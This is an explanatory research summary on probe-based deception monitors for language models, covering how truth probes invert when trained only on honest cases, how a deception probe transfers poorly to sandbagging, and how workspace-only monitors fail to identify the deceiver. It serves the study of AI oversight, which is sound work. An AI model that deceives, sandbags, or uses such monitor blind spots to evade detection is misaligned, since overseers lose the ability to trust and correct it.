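Deception monitors often probe for truth or honesty rather than for specific facts. If a model answers truthfully in every training example, a probe trained on those examples can't distinguish the truth from whatever the model is about to output. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), probes trained only on such examples ranked true and false almost exactly backwards at the final layer when the model deceived. Probes trained on a mixture of honest and deceptive cases separated true from false perfectly. Propositional probes are less exposed to this problem because they read the activations at the words of the text, before the model answers.

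*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) reports a related failure, in which a deception probe scored only 0.61 on cases of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), where 0.5 is chance. A probe trained on those cases scored 0.87 using just 100 dimensions of the same activations. The activations contained the information, but the original probe had learned a direction that didn't transfer.

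Detecting a deceptive plan also requires binding. A model's plan to deceive its user involves the same concepts as a user's plan to deceive the model, and only the roles differ. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) tested whether a monitor could tell such cases apart by reading the "verbalizable workspace", a small part of the residual stream that researchers can translate into words. They trained probes to read who acted on whom in sentences about pairs such as a doctor and a nurse.

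In three models with 12 to 27 billion parameters, the probes were right about 98% of the time on the full residual stream but only 57–59% of the time on the workspace (chance is 50%). Probes on random subspaces of the same size did slightly better than those on the workspace. A monitor that reads only the workspace could therefore detect deception as a topic but fail to identify the deceiver.

The 98% applies to pairs of nouns the probes had seen in training. Probes at the same position in the sentence scored below chance on a new pair, even with the full residual stream, so they had not learned a general way to read roles. The workspace may also matter more than the probe results suggest. Removing its ten most active directions at the noun reduced one model's accuracy on roles from 99% to 74%, while removing random directions did little specific damage to binding.
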